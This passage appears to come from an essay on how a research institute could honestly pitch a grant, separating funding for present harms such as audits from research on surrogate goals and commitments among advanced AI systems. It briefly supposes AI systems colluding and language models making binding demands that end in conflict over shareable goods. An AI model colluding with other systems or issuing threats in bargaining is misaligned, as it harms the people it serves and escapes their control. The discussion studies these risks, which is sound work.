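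In this version, the institute discloses its main motive, ties the money for present harm to work that might reduce it, and does not use collusion to justify surrogate goals. The consumer charity would probably pay for the audits and decline the rest. A funder concerned with s-risks might decline the audits, pay for the rest, and ask why the proposal included audits. The institute might end up with two funders or with less money. If it raised less, the shortfall would roughly measure how much the first application had gained from a misunderstanding.

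Research on surrogate goals may still be a poor investment, even if the institute describes it honestly. Its value depends on whether later systems will make threats as bargaining theory describes, and whether work done now will last long enough to influence them. But with an honest description, the institute would be asking the funder to judge those questions instead of using petrol prices to obscure them.

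A different present failure could support the larger part of the grant. Suppose language models that could make binding demands fought over something they could have shared, and newer models that understood the rules did the same. The institute could fairly cite that result when raising money for research on commitments among advanced systems, because the suspected cause would be the same in present and advanced systems. It would still have to tell donors that nobody had yet been harmed.
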